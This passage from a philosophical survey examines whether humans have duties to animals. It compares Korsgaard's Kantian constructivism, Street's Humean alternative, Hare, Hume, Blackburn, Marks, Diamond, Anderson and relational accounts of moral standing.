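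Korsgaard treats claims of human superiority in a similar way. She thinks it makes no sense to rank animals below humans for not being moral, because moral standards don't apply to them. She also rejects the claim that human lives are better because they contain music and science. Music isn't good for a pig that can't appreciate it, she argues, so the pig's life is no worse without it.

If no standpoint shows that people matter more than pigs, then it seems none shows that they matter equally. Korsgaard also holds that we can't add up the goods of different creatures, which would make it hard to say that a farmer should give up a cage because the hen would gain much more than he would lose. According to Müller, Korsgaard wants duties to animals to be as important as duties to people but doesn't show that they are. Korsgaard could reply that being an end in itself is a status and not a quantity.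 Still, it isn't obvious how her theory would guide someone who can save either a child or a pig from a burning barn, but not both.

### Valuing only one's reason

A follower of Kant can grant that people treat food and comfort as worth having before they choose them, and still deny that this commits anyone to caring about pigs. Hungry, frightened people reason badly, so perhaps a person must value food, rest and freedom from pain only because they keep her able to reason. In that case she would still be valuing herself as a rational being.

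Korsgaard points out that people share many of these interests, such as physical enjoyment and freedom from suffering, with other animals. This is a convincing account of what people value. A dying woman who takes morphine, knowing it will cloud her mind, puts relief from suffering ahead of protecting her reason. But Korsgaard's argument is about what people *must* value in order to act rationally, and the woman's choice doesn't show that someone who valued only their own reason would be unable to act.

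In the 2004 lecture, Korsgaard supports the point with a question that the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested to her, in the style of R. M. Hare: if you were about to lose your reason but could decide now whether you would be tortured afterwards, could you honestly say that it won't matter? Carruthers might reply that the being who suffers would no longer be you. But most people who believed that would still want to spare it, which suggests that they care about suffering even in a being that is not a rational agent. The question is likely to persuade nearly everyone who considers it, though someone who answered "it won't matter" would be odd but not inconsistent.

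Someone can reject the argument and still accept its conclusion. In *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021) disputes some of the central ideas in Korsgaard's book but agrees with her that people should change much of what they do to animals, especially in farming and experiments.

It is also unclear whether Korsgaard's duties are owed *to* the pig. She says that a person can owe someone a duty either because that individual has the authority to make the law or because the law gives them a claim. On her view, people owe duties to pigs only in the second way. Müller objects that Kant already recognised duties that protect animals but do not depend on the animals having any authority, and called them duties *regarding* animals. He thinks Korsgaard has greatly extended these indirect duties and renamed them.

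Whose good the duty serves matters more than what the duty is called. Kant thinks the man should feed his old horse to preserve his own sympathy, while Korsgaard thinks he should feed it because what is good for the horse matters. Her reason is enough to make the duty direct in the ordinary sense. Müller is right, though, that the horse's claim gets its authority from human beings. Korsgaard writes that animal nature is an end in itself "because our own legislation makes it so". She doesn't think this makes the duty a convention, because nobody voted on the law and, if her argument works, no rational being can opt out of it.

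### Street's Humean alternative

Street agrees with Korsgaard that there was no value before there were creatures that valued things. But she thinks a person has a reason to do something only if the reason follows from the facts and the values that person already holds. This view, called Humean constructivism after David Hume, allows people to be wrong about their reasons, since they can get the facts wrong or fail to see what their own values require. But it denies that any particular value follows from the act of valuing itself. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, say that Street explained the idea informally, and they try to give "ought" an exact meaning on which a person's practical commitments make "ought" claims true.

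Korsgaard imagines a person who steps back from her desires and asks whether she has any reason to value their objects. Street thinks this question can't be answered, and compares it to asking whether the Empire State Building is taller, without saying taller than what. People can use some of their values to judge other values, but someone who has set all her values aside has nothing left to judge with.

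Soucy (2023), in *What Can a Constructivist Say About Animal Ethics*, applies Street's criticisms to Korsgaard's argument about animals. In one of them, Street imagines a highly intelligent, reflective and consistent creature that lives as a worker in a colony like an ant's. It cares above all about its queen and colony, and it considers its own life important only as a tool for serving them. This creature values many things, so if such a creature is possible, valuing something doesn't require valuing oneself as an end.

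In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard says that valuing a person just is treating the things she cares about as worth pursuing simply because she cares about them. Someone who pursues her own ends in this way therefore values herself, whatever she says about her own importance, and even if those ends aren't selfish. Korsgaard wasn't writing about the ant, but her account implies that it values itself, because it cares about serving the queen and treats doing so as worthwhile.

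But the ant can reply that it feeds the queen because *she* matters, not because it cares about her. Suppose a drug would make the ant stop caring. If the queen mattered because the ant cared about her, the ant would lose nothing by neglecting her after taking the drug. Yet the ant would presumably refuse the drug, just as a parent would refuse one that removed all love for a child. The ant treats the queen's interests as worth pursuing because they are hers, so by Korsgaard's own test it values the queen. It is much less clear that the ant also values itself.

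The example of the ant may make little difference to how people act, since nearly everyone, unlike the ant, treats an end to their own pain as worth pursuing. But then Korsgaard's argument depends on what people happen to value, as Street holds.

### A standpoint that nobody occupies

Soucy accepts Korsgaard's claim that everything important is important to someone, but uses it to argue against her conclusion. A pig tries to keep itself alive and well, and Korsgaard infers that every moral agent must respect this. Soucy asks for whom the pig's efforts create that obligation. They don't create it for Street's ant, or for a person with no concern for pigs. If they create it for everybody regardless of what anybody values, Korsgaard seems to be judging from a standpoint that belongs to no one, which is what she accuses people of doing when they say that humans are simply more important.

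Soucy also questions the idea of a creature functioning well. Natural selection shaped what pigs and people do to stay alive and reproduce, and only someone who already has values can say whether that deserves to continue. Calling it good because the organism works that way would be deriving an "ought" from an "is".

A defender of Korsgaard can answer much of this. Korsgaard says that an organism's function exists from the organism's own point of view, so she isn't judging pigs by an outside standard. She also claims that each person, reasoning from their own standpoint, will find that they already treat a creature's good as worth pursuing. If every standpoint contains that commitment, she doesn't need a further standpoint that belongs to nobody. Soucy's charge therefore succeeds only if some standpoint lacks the commitment, which returns the dispute to the case of the ant.

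Korsgaard's argument still has a gap. Even if each creature has to treat itself as an end, it doesn't obviously follow that each must treat all the others as ends. Carlson raised a similar doubt about Nagel. Korsgaard answers with the example of citizenship. If I say I may vote because I am a citizen, I can't deny that you may vote because you are one too. She argues that being an end in itself is a standing of this kind, so no one can value it in herself and ignore it in others.

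The comparison works for anyone who claims a standing. A citizen who says "I may vote" makes a claim on the officials at the polling station, but someone who says "I want some coffee" may not be making a claim on anyone.

### The perfectly coherent Caligula

Imagine a version of the emperor Caligula who values torturing people above everything else, has made no mistake about the facts, and has values that all fit together. Street's Humean constructivism notoriously implies that he has strong reasons to torture people. Korsgaard would say he must have reasoned badly somewhere, and a realist would say his victims' agony gives him a reason to stop whether or not he cares.

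Street accepts the consequence and tries to make it less alarming. Real people who enjoy cruelty nearly always have other values that conflict with it, or false beliefs about their victims. She thinks anyone who imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula in detail would find him more like an alien than a human being. His reasons to torture people also don't take away anyone else's reasons to stop him. The rest of us can find him repugnant, defend ourselves and lock him up, because our own values require it.

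People who hold this view can still object morally to atrocities, despite what critics say, but their objection comes from their own values and gives Caligula himself no reason to stop. Soucy grants that in a world containing only coherent Caligulas, no one would have grounds in their own values to condemn what they did. People who find that world horrible are judging it by their own values, and its inhabitants might find ours just as horrible.

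The reassurance that such a person would be almost alien doesn't carry over to animals, because ordinary people can know that pigs suffer and not mind. Soucy concedes that giving animals little moral weight, or simply valuing eating them, is common and may be perfectly coherent.

### From oneself to every creature that feels pain

In an undergraduate thesis, *Euthyphro, Non-Conditional Valuing, and the Possibility for Evaluative Error*, Elisabeth Holmes (2020) tries to derive duties to animals within Street's framework. Holmes agrees with Street that neither realism nor Kantian constructivism supports such duties. The argument starts from a value that most people hold, that others should not harm them, and supposes that they hold it unconditionally. If they do, Holmes argues, rational consistency obliges them not to harm any other creature that can feel pain.

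The value has to be unconditional for the argument to extend to animals. If a person thinks nobody should hurt her so long as she is clever, useful or able to hit back, her principle doesn't cover pigs. But if she thinks hurting her would still be wrong after she lost all those qualities, she can't use them to explain why hurting a pig is different. Her remaining reason is that it would cause her pain, and hurting a pig causes it pain too.

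She could say instead that what remains is that she is *herself*. "Nobody should harm me, whatever I become" is unconditional, but it applies only to her. To conclude that nobody should harm pigs, she needs a more general value, such as "nobody should harm a creature that can suffer". Many people hold something like it, and Holmes's argument can show them that it covers more than they had noticed. But a Humean constructivist can't say that everybody *has* to hold it. The argument also can't work on the ant, which would let itself be harmed for the colony's sake without complaint.

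### A farmer who cares nothing for pigs

Suppose a farmer keeps sows in crates too narrow to turn around in. He knows they suffer. He loves his family, keeps his word, wants to hand on a profitable farm, and calls the dentist when his tooth hurts. He takes no pleasure in the sows' suffering, but he doesn't care about them at all, and none of his other values requires him to care, however carefully he thinks them through.

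Kant can tell the farmer that he is letting his sympathy weaken and owes it to himself to stop. The farmer may answer that after thirty years of using the crates he is still a tender father and a good neighbour. Even if Kant persuades him to strengthen his sympathy, he could do so by visiting the sick and keep using the crates.

Suppose someone who denies that we have duties to animals has a toothache. He thinks getting it treated is worthwhile, and he would object if a neighbour's car blocked his drive and made him miss the appointment. Korsgaard can ask him what makes the treatment worthwhile. If he says that the tooth hurts, she can reply that a crate also hurts a sow. If he says that his pain matters because he is rational, she can ask whether he would mind being tortured after losing his reason. If he says that it matters because it is *his*, she can reply that this gives his neighbour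 no reason to move the car, and that a principle that stops there would rule out duties to people as well as to animals. He would also have to explain what makes the man with the toothache tomorrow the same person as himself.

The farmer's best answer is to claim only that he wants the pain to stop, that he pays the dentist for her trouble, and that neighbours keep each other's drives clear because it suits them all. Gauthier's bargainers talk this way, and it doesn't assume that his toothache gives anyone else a reason to act. But Korsgaard thinks that wanting something isn't enough for a self-conscious being. Once he notices that he wants it, he has to ask whether it is worth pursuing, and she holds that a person who refused to value himself would have no reasons to act at all.

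This seems too strong. People sometimes eat a second slice of cake while thinking that it isn't worth it. The farmer is less likely to have spent thirty years building up his farm without thinking the effort worthwhile, but he may mean only that it was worthwhile *to him*. Korsgaard needs to show that nobody can coherently mean only that, but her argument never quite rules it out.

If Korsgaard could show this, she could tell the farmer that he is being irrational, which Street can't. Her principle would apply to him whether or not he accepted it. Korsgaard compares such principles to rules of logic. A man who can't see how "if A then B" and "A" lead to "B" still has a reason to draw the conclusion, and adding the rule to his premises wouldn't help him. She would also ask the farmer for much more than wider crates. Korsgaard holds that an animal's good consists in its functioning well, which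 is essentially the same as its life. She concludes that people should not eat animals even if farmers treat them humanely.

Street can question whether the farmer is as consistent as he seems. If he would object to a neighbour burning a sow for fun, and object for the sow's sake, he already holds a value that counts against the crates. Soucy adds that a Humean constructivist can point to new evidence about what pigs feel, or to interests the farmer shares with other people, such as protecting the environment. The constructivist can also ask Holmes's question of whether the farmer's objection to being harmed has any conditions. These challenges may work on most real farmers. But this farmer's values stay consistent under all of them, and then, as Walden puts the Humean side of the dispute, there is "no ground for saying that you nonetheless have a reason" to ease the suffering.

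The farmer's neighbours can still have reasons to outlaw his crates, even if they don't believe that their values are objectively correct or that he has made a mistake. Harman said much the same about people whom no moral consideration could move. But Harman based moral demands on what a group has agreed to, while Street bases reasons on each person's own values. On Street's view, a woman in a village that has always used crates could have a duty to the sows that her neighbours lack, and village custom couldn't cancel it. She could also be wrong about her duty if she misunderstood what her own values required. Her duty wouldn't be a convention, but it wouldn't be a fact that bound the farmer either.

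Soucy is optimistic that communities can agree about animals, because people who share a history, a culture and an evolutionary past tend to share some basic values. This is plausible, but the same past also gave most of them a taste for pork and a preference for their own species, so they might well agree that keeping pigs in crates is acceptable.

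## Can cruelty be wrong if there are no moral facts?

Korsgaard and Street disagree about which duties follow from valuing things, but both think claims about duties can be true. Most philosophers who deny that moral facts exist still oppose cruelty. They have to explain what someone is doing when she says "it is wrong to torture a cat", and whether anyone who disagrees with her is mistaken.

### Prescribing for the cat's position

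R. M. Hare, Singer's teacher at Oxford, thought that moral judgments work partly like commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on his view, anyone who sincerely says "nobody ought to torture cats" also accepts the imperative "let nobody torture cats". Facts about cats don't entail that imperative. But moral judgments must also be universal, so she has to judge all similar acts the same way, whoever does them and whoever suffers them.

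Hare illustrated these two requirements with an example about debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. B can say "I will put A in prison" without difficulty. But if he says he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C ought to imprison him, and he probably can't accept that. The argument works even if B has no debts, because the principle covers the imagined case in which he is the debtor.

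The argument extends to animals because Hare thought the word "I" implies nothing about what kind of being the speaker is. Someone who judges that it is all right to torture a cat must therefore accept this for the case in which he is the cat, and must give the cat's preferences the same weight as his own. Suppose a boy wants to torture a cat for enjoyment, and on some common scale his wish has a strength of 3 and the cat's wish for it to stop has a strength of 50. He can't rationally accept a principle that satisfies the weaker wish at the expense of the stronger if he might be in either position. Hare was also willing to imagine being a stove or a tree, but thought this pointless because he couldn't care what happened to him if he became one.

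The same reasoning can count against the cat. If twenty spectators each enjoy the torture with a strength of 3, their preferences add up to 60 and outweigh the cat's. Hare was also inclined to count preferences about things that never affect the people who have them, such as what their neighbours eat. People have many such preferences, and cats presumably have very few.

Hare answered that people shouldn't usually do such sums. He distinguished critical thinking, which weighs everyone's preferences, from intuitive thinking, which follows simple principles that people have good reason to adopt. A firm principle against cruelty will probably do more good than a habit of looking for exceptions. Bernard Williams objected that people can't easily see cruelty as simply intolerable while believing that seeing it this way is only a means to satisfying preferences.

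Hare's theory gives animals less protection against painless killing. Delon (2020) explains in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* that Hare thought a happy life is better for an animal than no life at all, "even if it is a short one", and concluded that people may raise animals in good conditions and kill them for food. Delon argues that the theory can't support both this practice and respect for animals, because anyone who thinks of animals as replaceable will find it hard to respect them.

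The meaning of moral words probably can't settle so much either. Gale argues in *Hare's Error* that utilitarianism is at best one of the principles consistent with Hare's account of moral language. The boy can also avoid the argument by making no moral judgment, a possibility that troubled Singer.

### Sympathy and a common point of view

David Hume traced moral judgments to feeling. Carter (2000), in *Humean Nature*, explains how Hume thought one person comes to share another's pain. A man hears a woman scream and infers that she is in pain. Because she resembles him, he connects the idea of her pain with his idea of himself, which is always vivid. This makes the idea of her pain more vivid, until it becomes a feeling and he winces. Hume compared people to "strings equally wound up", each of which moves when another does.

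Carter thinks we can sympathize with an animal to the extent that it resembles us, for example if we see fear in its eyes or it squeals when hurt. We can't sympathize with soil or water, so he rejects Callicott's attempt to base concern for whole ecosystems on Hume's account of sympathy. Resemblance also makes sympathy uneven. Most people sympathize more readily with a cat than with a fish, and more readily with their own cat than with a stray.

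Hume noticed that people feel more for friends than for strangers. If everyone judged from their own position, they would constantly contradict each other, so they learn to judge from "steady and general points of view". They consider everyone a person's character affects, not only those they love.

In Carter's example, Mary, Tom and Jane see Fred kicking a cat. They each disapprove and feel that they can *see* how vicious he is. Peter feels nothing, but he suspects that he is biased because Fred is his brother, so he adopts the others' point of view and concludes that Fred is vicious. Hume compared vice to colours and sounds, which he thought exist in the mind and not in objects, and he wrote that our feelings stain the things we look at and so produce "a new creation". On this reading of Hume, people with similar feelings project the same viciousness onto Fred and then treat it as something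 that anyone ought to notice. Mary and Peter can therefore contradict each other, which they couldn't do if each were only reporting a feeling.

However, if Peter were the only one who minded, the same reasoning might lead him to decide that he was too soft about cats, since the other three people saw nothing wrong. Carter can reply that people also have to give reasons, and that a reason applies to every relevantly similar case. If the other three condemn kicking a child because it hurts, Peter can ask them why the cat's pain is different. Singer and Regan argue in much the same way, and all these arguments have to start from a judgment that the other side already accepts.

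The comparison with colour also seems to imply that torturing cats would no longer be vicious if everyone came to enjoy watching them suffer. After all, if everyone's eyes changed so that grass looked red, we might well say that grass had become red. Carter can explain why people would deny that torture could stop being vicious in this way. Once they have projected viciousness onto an act, they think the act is vicious whether or not anyone notices. But this explanation doesn't make their belief true, and on Mackie's account of projection, which Carter cites, these moral features are "fictitious".

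### Wrong even if everyone approved

Simon Blackburn wanted to keep the idea of projection without concluding that ordinary moral talk is mistaken. Clark's *What is the Difference between a Moral Realist and a Moral Anti-realist?* (2013) describes Blackburn's quasi-realism as a form of expressivism that tries to vindicate people's realist-sounding talk.

Suppose "torturing cats is wrong" expresses disapproval of torturing cats. Someone who says "if torturing cats is wrong, then paying someone to torture them is wrong" hasn't yet disapproved of anything, but the two sentences together entail that paying for it is wrong. This entailment is difficult to explain if moral sentences express attitudes. The philosopher Peter Geach raised this kind of objection against Hare, who replied that the "if" sentence works as a rule for getting from one prescription to another. Blackburn's early answer was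 similar. He thought the speaker is rejecting the combination of disapproving of torturing cats and not minding paying for it. Critics reply that this makes a person who refuses the conclusion objectionable, but doesn't show that she has contradicted herself.

On Blackburn's reading, people who deny that there are moral facts can still say "torturing cats would be wrong even if we all approved of it", although the sentence seems to belong only to realists. The inhabitants of a world where everyone approved would say the torture was fine, but Blackburn takes the sentence to express our own judgment of that world, made with our present attitudes. If we object to the cat's agony, we will object to it there too, because the cat suffers just as much.

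Blackburn imagined someone who says that kicking dogs would be right if people felt differently about it. On Blackburn's account, this person is expressing a moral attitude, and an unpleasant one, because he lets people's feelings decide whether kicking a dog matters and ignores the dog's pain. An expressivist doesn't have to share that attitude and can condemn it. If someone asks her why it is wrong to kick dogs, she can say "because it hurts them" without adding "and because I disapprove".

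Quasi-realists can therefore agree with realists that the wrongness of cruelty doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *I Can't Relax! You're Driving Me Quasi!*, Ingram (2015) explains that the two sides differ over what kind of commitment this is. Robust realists treat it as a claim about what exists, which needs a metaphysical defence. Quasi-realists think it can only be a moral commitment, so defending it means explaining what is so bad about cruelty.

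If Blackburn can say everything a realist says, it is hard to tell what he denies. He can even say that it is *true* that torturing cats is wrong, because on a minimalist theory of truth this adds nothing to saying that torturing cats is wrong. Clark thinks the remaining difference is that realists include moral entities or properties in their account of what exists, and anti-realists don't. An expressivist can explain why Mary condemns Fred by mentioning the cat's pain and Mary's feelings, without mentioning any wrongness that she has detected.

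Someone in the imagined world could say that torturing cats would be fine even if everyone *disapproved* of it, and mean this in the same way that Blackburn means the opposite. I think Blackburn is entitled to reply that this person is wrong, but his reply draws on the attitudes that the person rejects.

### Opposing cruelty without morality

Error theorists think that "it is wrong to torture a cat" is false. The American philosopher Joel Marks came to this view soon after finishing a moral defense of animals, when he decided that there was no such thing as morality. In that defense, he recalls in *Amoral Animal Rights*, he had argued that a cat is an end in herself because things matter to her, whereas a vase has value only because someone values it.

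He gives two reasons. One is that the best explanation of the world doesn't need moral facts, and can explain why people believe in them anyway. The other is that fully informed people would prefer to give up believing in moral facts, because the belief tends to make them angry, hypocritical and arrogant, among other things. The second reason doesn't bear on whether there are moral facts, and to support it he would need evidence that people who give up morality become more tolerant and compassionate.

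Marks still wants people to treat every sentient being as an end in itself, but he no longer says that they ought to. He calls his new view "desirism". Its main principle is a prediction that someone who still wants to do something after a reasonable amount of research and reflection will do it, other things being equal. Marks remains a vegan because he doesn't want to be complicit in treating animals as things. After years of study, he also still wants farming, animal experiments and the pet trade to end, but he accepts that his other desires might sometimes outweigh this one.

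A moral philosopher will object that Marks has explained his diet without justifying it. Marks answers that a preference based on true or rationally held beliefs "has all the justification there could be". This gives informed desires a special status that needs some defence. Suppose a man refuses to watch films about slaughterhouses because he wants to keep enjoying bacon. If nothing is objectively better than anything else, he hasn't failed at anything. Marks can only say that he wants his own desires to be ones he would still have after learning the facts, and hope that other people want this too.

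He wants legal rights for animals, and he suggests that amoralists may need to rely partly on moral and religious arguments to win a majority. But he also wants honesty to prevail, even if this delays the end of animal farming, and an advocate who tells voters that cruelty is wrong while believing that nothing is wrong isn't being honest with them. He also recommends a method that avoids this problem, which is to direct people to books and films that show what happens to animals and let them find out what they want.

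*Ethics Without Errors*, a thesis on error theory, considers what people should do once they accept that all moral claims are false. It argues that we can't do without ethical talk in practice, and that this counts against error theory. Marks has given up moral talk, at least in his own thinking, and still campaigns for animals, so he seems to be a counterexample. But he first became a vegan for moral reasons, and his case doesn't show whether people who had never believed in morality would come to care as much.

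### Disagreement about moral status

In *Why Moral Status Matters for Metaethics*, Arruda (2019) argues that the idea of moral status can help us choose between realism and quasi-realism. She thinks a metaethical theory has to explain moral status without relying on the theory's own metaphysical claims, such as the claim that there are mind-independent facts about status. The explanation must also be consistent with people's continuing disagreement about what gives a being moral status. She concludes that naturalist realism meets both requirements and that quasi-realism fails the second.

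Disagreement about why an animal has moral status might favour naturalism. Suppose one person thinks a cat has moral status because it can suffer, and another thinks it does because it is what Regan calls a subject-of-a-life. If moral status is a natural property, they can be disagreeing about what that property is, much as scientists once disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion. A quasi-realist has to explain the disagreement through the two people's attitudes, but both condemn torturing the cat, so their attitudes seem to agree.

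A quasi-realist can answer by asking the two people about other animals. If a creature can feel pain but has no memory and no sense of its future, the first person will object, for the creature's sake, to hurting it, and the second may not. Their attitudes differ because the first person is responding to suffering and the second to a richer kind of mental life. They agree about cats but disagree about some other creatures. If they agreed about every possible creature and still named different grounds, the quasi-realist would have more trouble answering, but it would also be less clear what the two people were disagreeing about.

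Naturalists also have difficulty explaining disagreement. The comparison with heat works only if both people use "moral status" for the same property. On the kind of naturalism known as Cornell realism, a moral word refers to whatever property its use is connected with in the right way. Suppose one community has always used "moral status" for beings that can suffer, and another for beings that can reason. If the first says that cats have moral status and the second denies it, both may be right, because they are talking about different properties. Yet they seem to disagree, and their disagreement may affect whether a cat is tortured. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) reports that Cornell realists have struggled to make sense of genuine moral disagreement. *Moral Kombat* argues that another version, analytic naturalism, has no special problem with disagreement between communities.

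Streumer's solution in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (2025) would undercut Arruda's conclusion. He argues that realists who reduce moral properties to other properties can explain disagreement by copying what expressivists say about it, and that the remaining difference between the two views is then unimportant. If naturalists need to borrow the quasi-realist's explanation, disagreement can't be a reason to prefer naturalism. Arruda's argument therefore seems to need a version of naturalism that can explain, without the quasi-realist's explanation, how people with very different standards are talking about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used disagreement to argue both for and against realism.

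### When the facts don't settle it

Suppose now that Peter isn't Fred's brother. He knows as well as Mary does what the cat feels when Fred kicks it, and he has thought about it carefully, but he still sees nothing wrong with kicking it.

Hare would ask Peter whether he could accept the kicking if he were the cat. If Peter says that it is morally all right but can't accept it from the cat's position, Hare can accuse him of inconsistency. This argument doesn't work if Peter makes no moral judgment. Hare had thought about this kind of failure in a setting he knew well, because the Japanese army had captured him in 1942 and made him work on the Burma railway. In an unpublished paper, he imagined interpreting for prisoners and trying to persuade the camp commander not to send sick men out to work. He could make the commander see what he was choosing, but after that, Hare wrote, "I can only leave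 him to choose". A realist could have added that the commander's choice was objectively wrong, but this probably wouldn't have changed the commander's mind.

For Hume, Mary and Peter can settle their dispute only if they are enough alike. He wrote about taste that where people differ in their makeup and neither is to blame, "we seek in vain for a standard". Carter suggests that the same point, applied to morality, would handle the case of psychopaths, whom we protect ourselves from rather than argue with. That answer doesn't work for Peter if he is kind to people and most of his town feels as he does about cats, because Mary can't tell him that he is missing what everyone else sees.

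Marks would say that Mary and Peter want different things. He admits that some people who watch animals closely will end up wanting to kill them, and he would leave to politics any disagreements that education and discussion can't resolve. He has to give up the idea that Peter is mistaken, but he doesn't regard this as a loss.

Blackburn gives up much less. On his view, Mary can say that Peter is wrong, that he would be wrong even if the whole world agreed with him, and that the cat's pain is the reason. She can't, however, point to a moral fact that explains why her attitude is the right one to have. Realists think there is such a fact, but Peter can claim that it supports his attitude, and Mary will then have to return to the cat's pain, as she would have done anyway.

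Believing in moral facts could still affect how confident Mary should be. If she and Peter are both trying to detect the same independent fact, and he is as careful and well informed as she is, then his disagreement is some evidence that she is wrong. This is why Crisp recommends suspending judgment in such cases. If Mary is an expressivist, she may take Peter's reaction as a reason to examine her own attitudes, but she doesn't have to treat it as evidence from an equally reliable observer of the same fact. So she may find it easier to stay sure that Fred shouldn't kick the cat if she doesn't believe in objective moral facts.

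## Do social practices decide which beings count?

Some philosophers think moral status comes from shared ways of living. They reject both Singer and Regan's view that it depends on an animal's capacities and the view that a contract sets it. For example, Mary and Peter disagree about whether Fred may kick the cat, but both would be startled if he cooked it. Where they live, cats have names and sleep indoors, and people know that a cat isn't food without knowing much about its mind.

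### Why people don't eat their dead

The American philosopher Cora Diamond, who draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, is a vegetarian but finds the usual arguments for vegetarianism obtuse. Singer and Regan ask why people who would never kill a severely disabled human being for food will kill an animal with similar capacities. Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, replies that people don't eat their dead, even when a car accident or lightning has killed them, and don't eat amputated limbs. Nobody's right to life is at stake in these cases, and a corpse can't suffer. It would distress people to think that others might eat them after death, but only because of what it is to eat a dead person, so the distress can't explain why doing it is wrong.

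Diamond argues that a vegetarian who objects only to killing and suffering should be happy to eat a cow struck by lightning. To be consistent, he should also think that only squeamishness stops us from eating dead people. Her own explanation is that a person is not something to eat. She treats this as one of the practices that give us the idea of a human being in the first place, not as a conclusion drawn from facts about people's minds. She says we learn how humans differ from animals partly by "sitting at a table where WE eat THEM".

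Names and funerals work the same way. When the schoolmaster Gradgrind, in Dickens's *Hard Times*, calls a child "Girl number twenty", he acts as if a human being were a thing to number, even though he doesn't take away something she has an interest in, as he would if he stole her inheritance. People hold a funeral for a baby who dies at two days old but not for a puppy, a difference that the baby's capacities can't explain.

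People give pets some of the character of a person. They name a pet, let it into the house and talk to it in ways they don't talk to cows. A family that fattened its rabbits to eat them wouldn't have pets in the usual sense. Diamond denies that pets' nature entitles them to this treatment, and a pet rabbit may well have the same capacities as one raised for meat.

Diamond's idea of a "fellow creature" covers more animals. She finds it in a poem by Walter de la Mare about a titmouse that comes to eat a palm-nut and flies off. Someone who sees the bird as a fellow creature sees it as company, and as mortal like himself. People who see animals this way extend to them ideas that belong to relations between people. They see feeding birds in winter as a kind of charity, and giving a hunted animal a sporting chance as a kind of fairness. They often eat their fellow creatures too, but treating an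 animal as one stage in the production of meat has no place in this way of thinking. Diamond contrasts a friend who raises and butchers his own pigs, which have "quite a good life", with a shopper who picks a chicken breast out of a supermarket freezer.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks an individual's own characteristics determine its basic moral status. In *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005), he admits that capacities can't easily justify treating human corpses differently from animal ones, but he asks whether the practice deserves to survive. He retells Herodotus's story of the Callatians, who ate their dead fathers and were horrified to learn that the Greeks burned theirs. McMahan says he would try to eat a piece of a human corpse, and would be right to, if a lunatic credibly threatened to kill his dog otherwise. He also suspects that if eating a small part of a corpse made people live much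 longer, they would soon mind it no more than they mind organ transplants.

Diamond allows for rituals and emergencies, so she can account for the Callatians and perhaps the lunatic. Routine, medically useful cannibalism is a harder case for her, because people can discuss it while still understanding what a human being is. McMahan adds that even if our concepts did contain a moral view, we could form better concepts.

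Diamond's examples still make a good case that people owe each other more than the protection of their interests. It is much harder to accept her claim that we can't point to a thing and say "whatever this is, it can suffer, so we ought not to make it suffer". The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought this so clearly false that she couldn't have meant it literally. Diamond replied that such words get their force from the ideas of human beings and animals that we bring to them. She may well be right about how people learn to respond to suffering, but a walker who finds a strange creature struggling in a snare seems to have a reason to free it before she has any idea what it is to her.

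### The freedom of the house

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson believes that animals have value in their own right and that some have rights. But in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life* (2005), she argues that we can't derive those rights from animals' capacities alone. She tests the idea on a series of cases.

Suppose a parrot and a disabled child could each learn as much language as a toddler. The child has a right to lessons, but it would be absurd to say that every parrot does. Singer could explain this by their interests, since a child needs language to live among people and a parrot gets on well without it. Anderson thinks this explanation is partly right but leaves out other differences. Suppose a pod of dolphins with minds equal to a toddler's is about to starve because its usual food has disappeared. The dolphins need food as badly as a hungry toddler would.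 People might feed them out of sympathy, or to protect the ecosystem, but she thinks only the toddler has a *right* to be fed.

She reasons that a right to food is empty unless somebody has the job of providing it, and that only a society can assign that job. Everyone can respect a right not to be attacked without dividing up any work. Children belong to human society from birth, while people have brought farm and zoo animals into it and left them no other way to get food. A farmer therefore has to feed his hens, but not their wild relatives in the jungle. House-trained pets also have a right to move freely around the house, because people can't tolerate a fouled home, not because bladder control is a moral achievement.

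Rats and mice that live in houses are Anderson's hardest case. They are subjects-of-a-life in Regan's sense, so on his theory they should have a right to life. But they live at people's expense and can't change their behaviour to suit anyone else, so she thinks people are permanently at war with them and may kill them, painfully if necessary. She doubts that weighing interests could justify this, since a dirty bedroom is surely a smaller evil than a painful death. She concludes that moral considerability "is not an intrinsic property of any creature" and depends on the relations it can have with us.

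The cases don't fully support the conclusion. Anderson grants that even vermin have some moral considerability and that nobody may torture them for fun. The simplest explanation is that a rat can suffer, regardless of its relations with people. Those relations may explain what more people owe an animal. McMahan could accept much of this. He agrees that special relations, such as a parent's to a child, give the people in them extra reasons, but he thinks our basic reasons not to harm others come from what they are like.

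The relations she describes also depend partly on whether an animal's behaviour lets people live at peace with it, so a society couldn't turn hens into vermin just by calling them that. She argues that people who had to exploit animals to survive couldn't grant them substantial rights, and that people who no longer have to do so have compelling reasons to grant them. If she is right, a society could be slow to recognise rights that depend on its own circumstances.

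In *A novel argument for vegetarianism?*, Milburn argues that eating meat disrespects the body of an animal that was a member of our political community. This argument would protect a dead hen's body, but perhaps not a wild duck's, and it gives no reason to stop eating eggs.

### Finding the properties afterwards

In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) reject the usual order of reasoning, in which philosophers start from a property they consider enough for moral status, such as sentience, and conclude that any being with that property has the status. They ask how anyone could know which property is the right one, or be sure that a being has it. They claim that people first decide who counts, in the course of living with others, and then justify the decision by "finding" suitable properties. They apply the same account to robots and AI systems.

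Suppose a family adopts a piglet, names her, lets her into the kitchen and is soon telling visitors how clever she is. Her littermates on the farm next door have numbers instead of names, and nobody mentions their intelligence. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think that language, technology and a lack of contact turn farm animals from a "who" into a "what". This plausibly explains why the piglet and her littermates are treated differently, and it fits Jaquet's suggestion that people who eat meat play down the importance of animals to ease their discomfort.

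But the littermates are presumably just as clever, whether or not anyone has noticed. The critic Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that how we relate to something already depends on its properties. The family could make friends with the piglet because she responded to them, which a turnip could not have done. Sven Nyholm, another critic, grants that people probably do respond first and look for properties later, but he denies that this makes the properties unimportant to how we should treat a being. A detective may suspect a man only because she dislikes him and still find good evidence that he is guilty.

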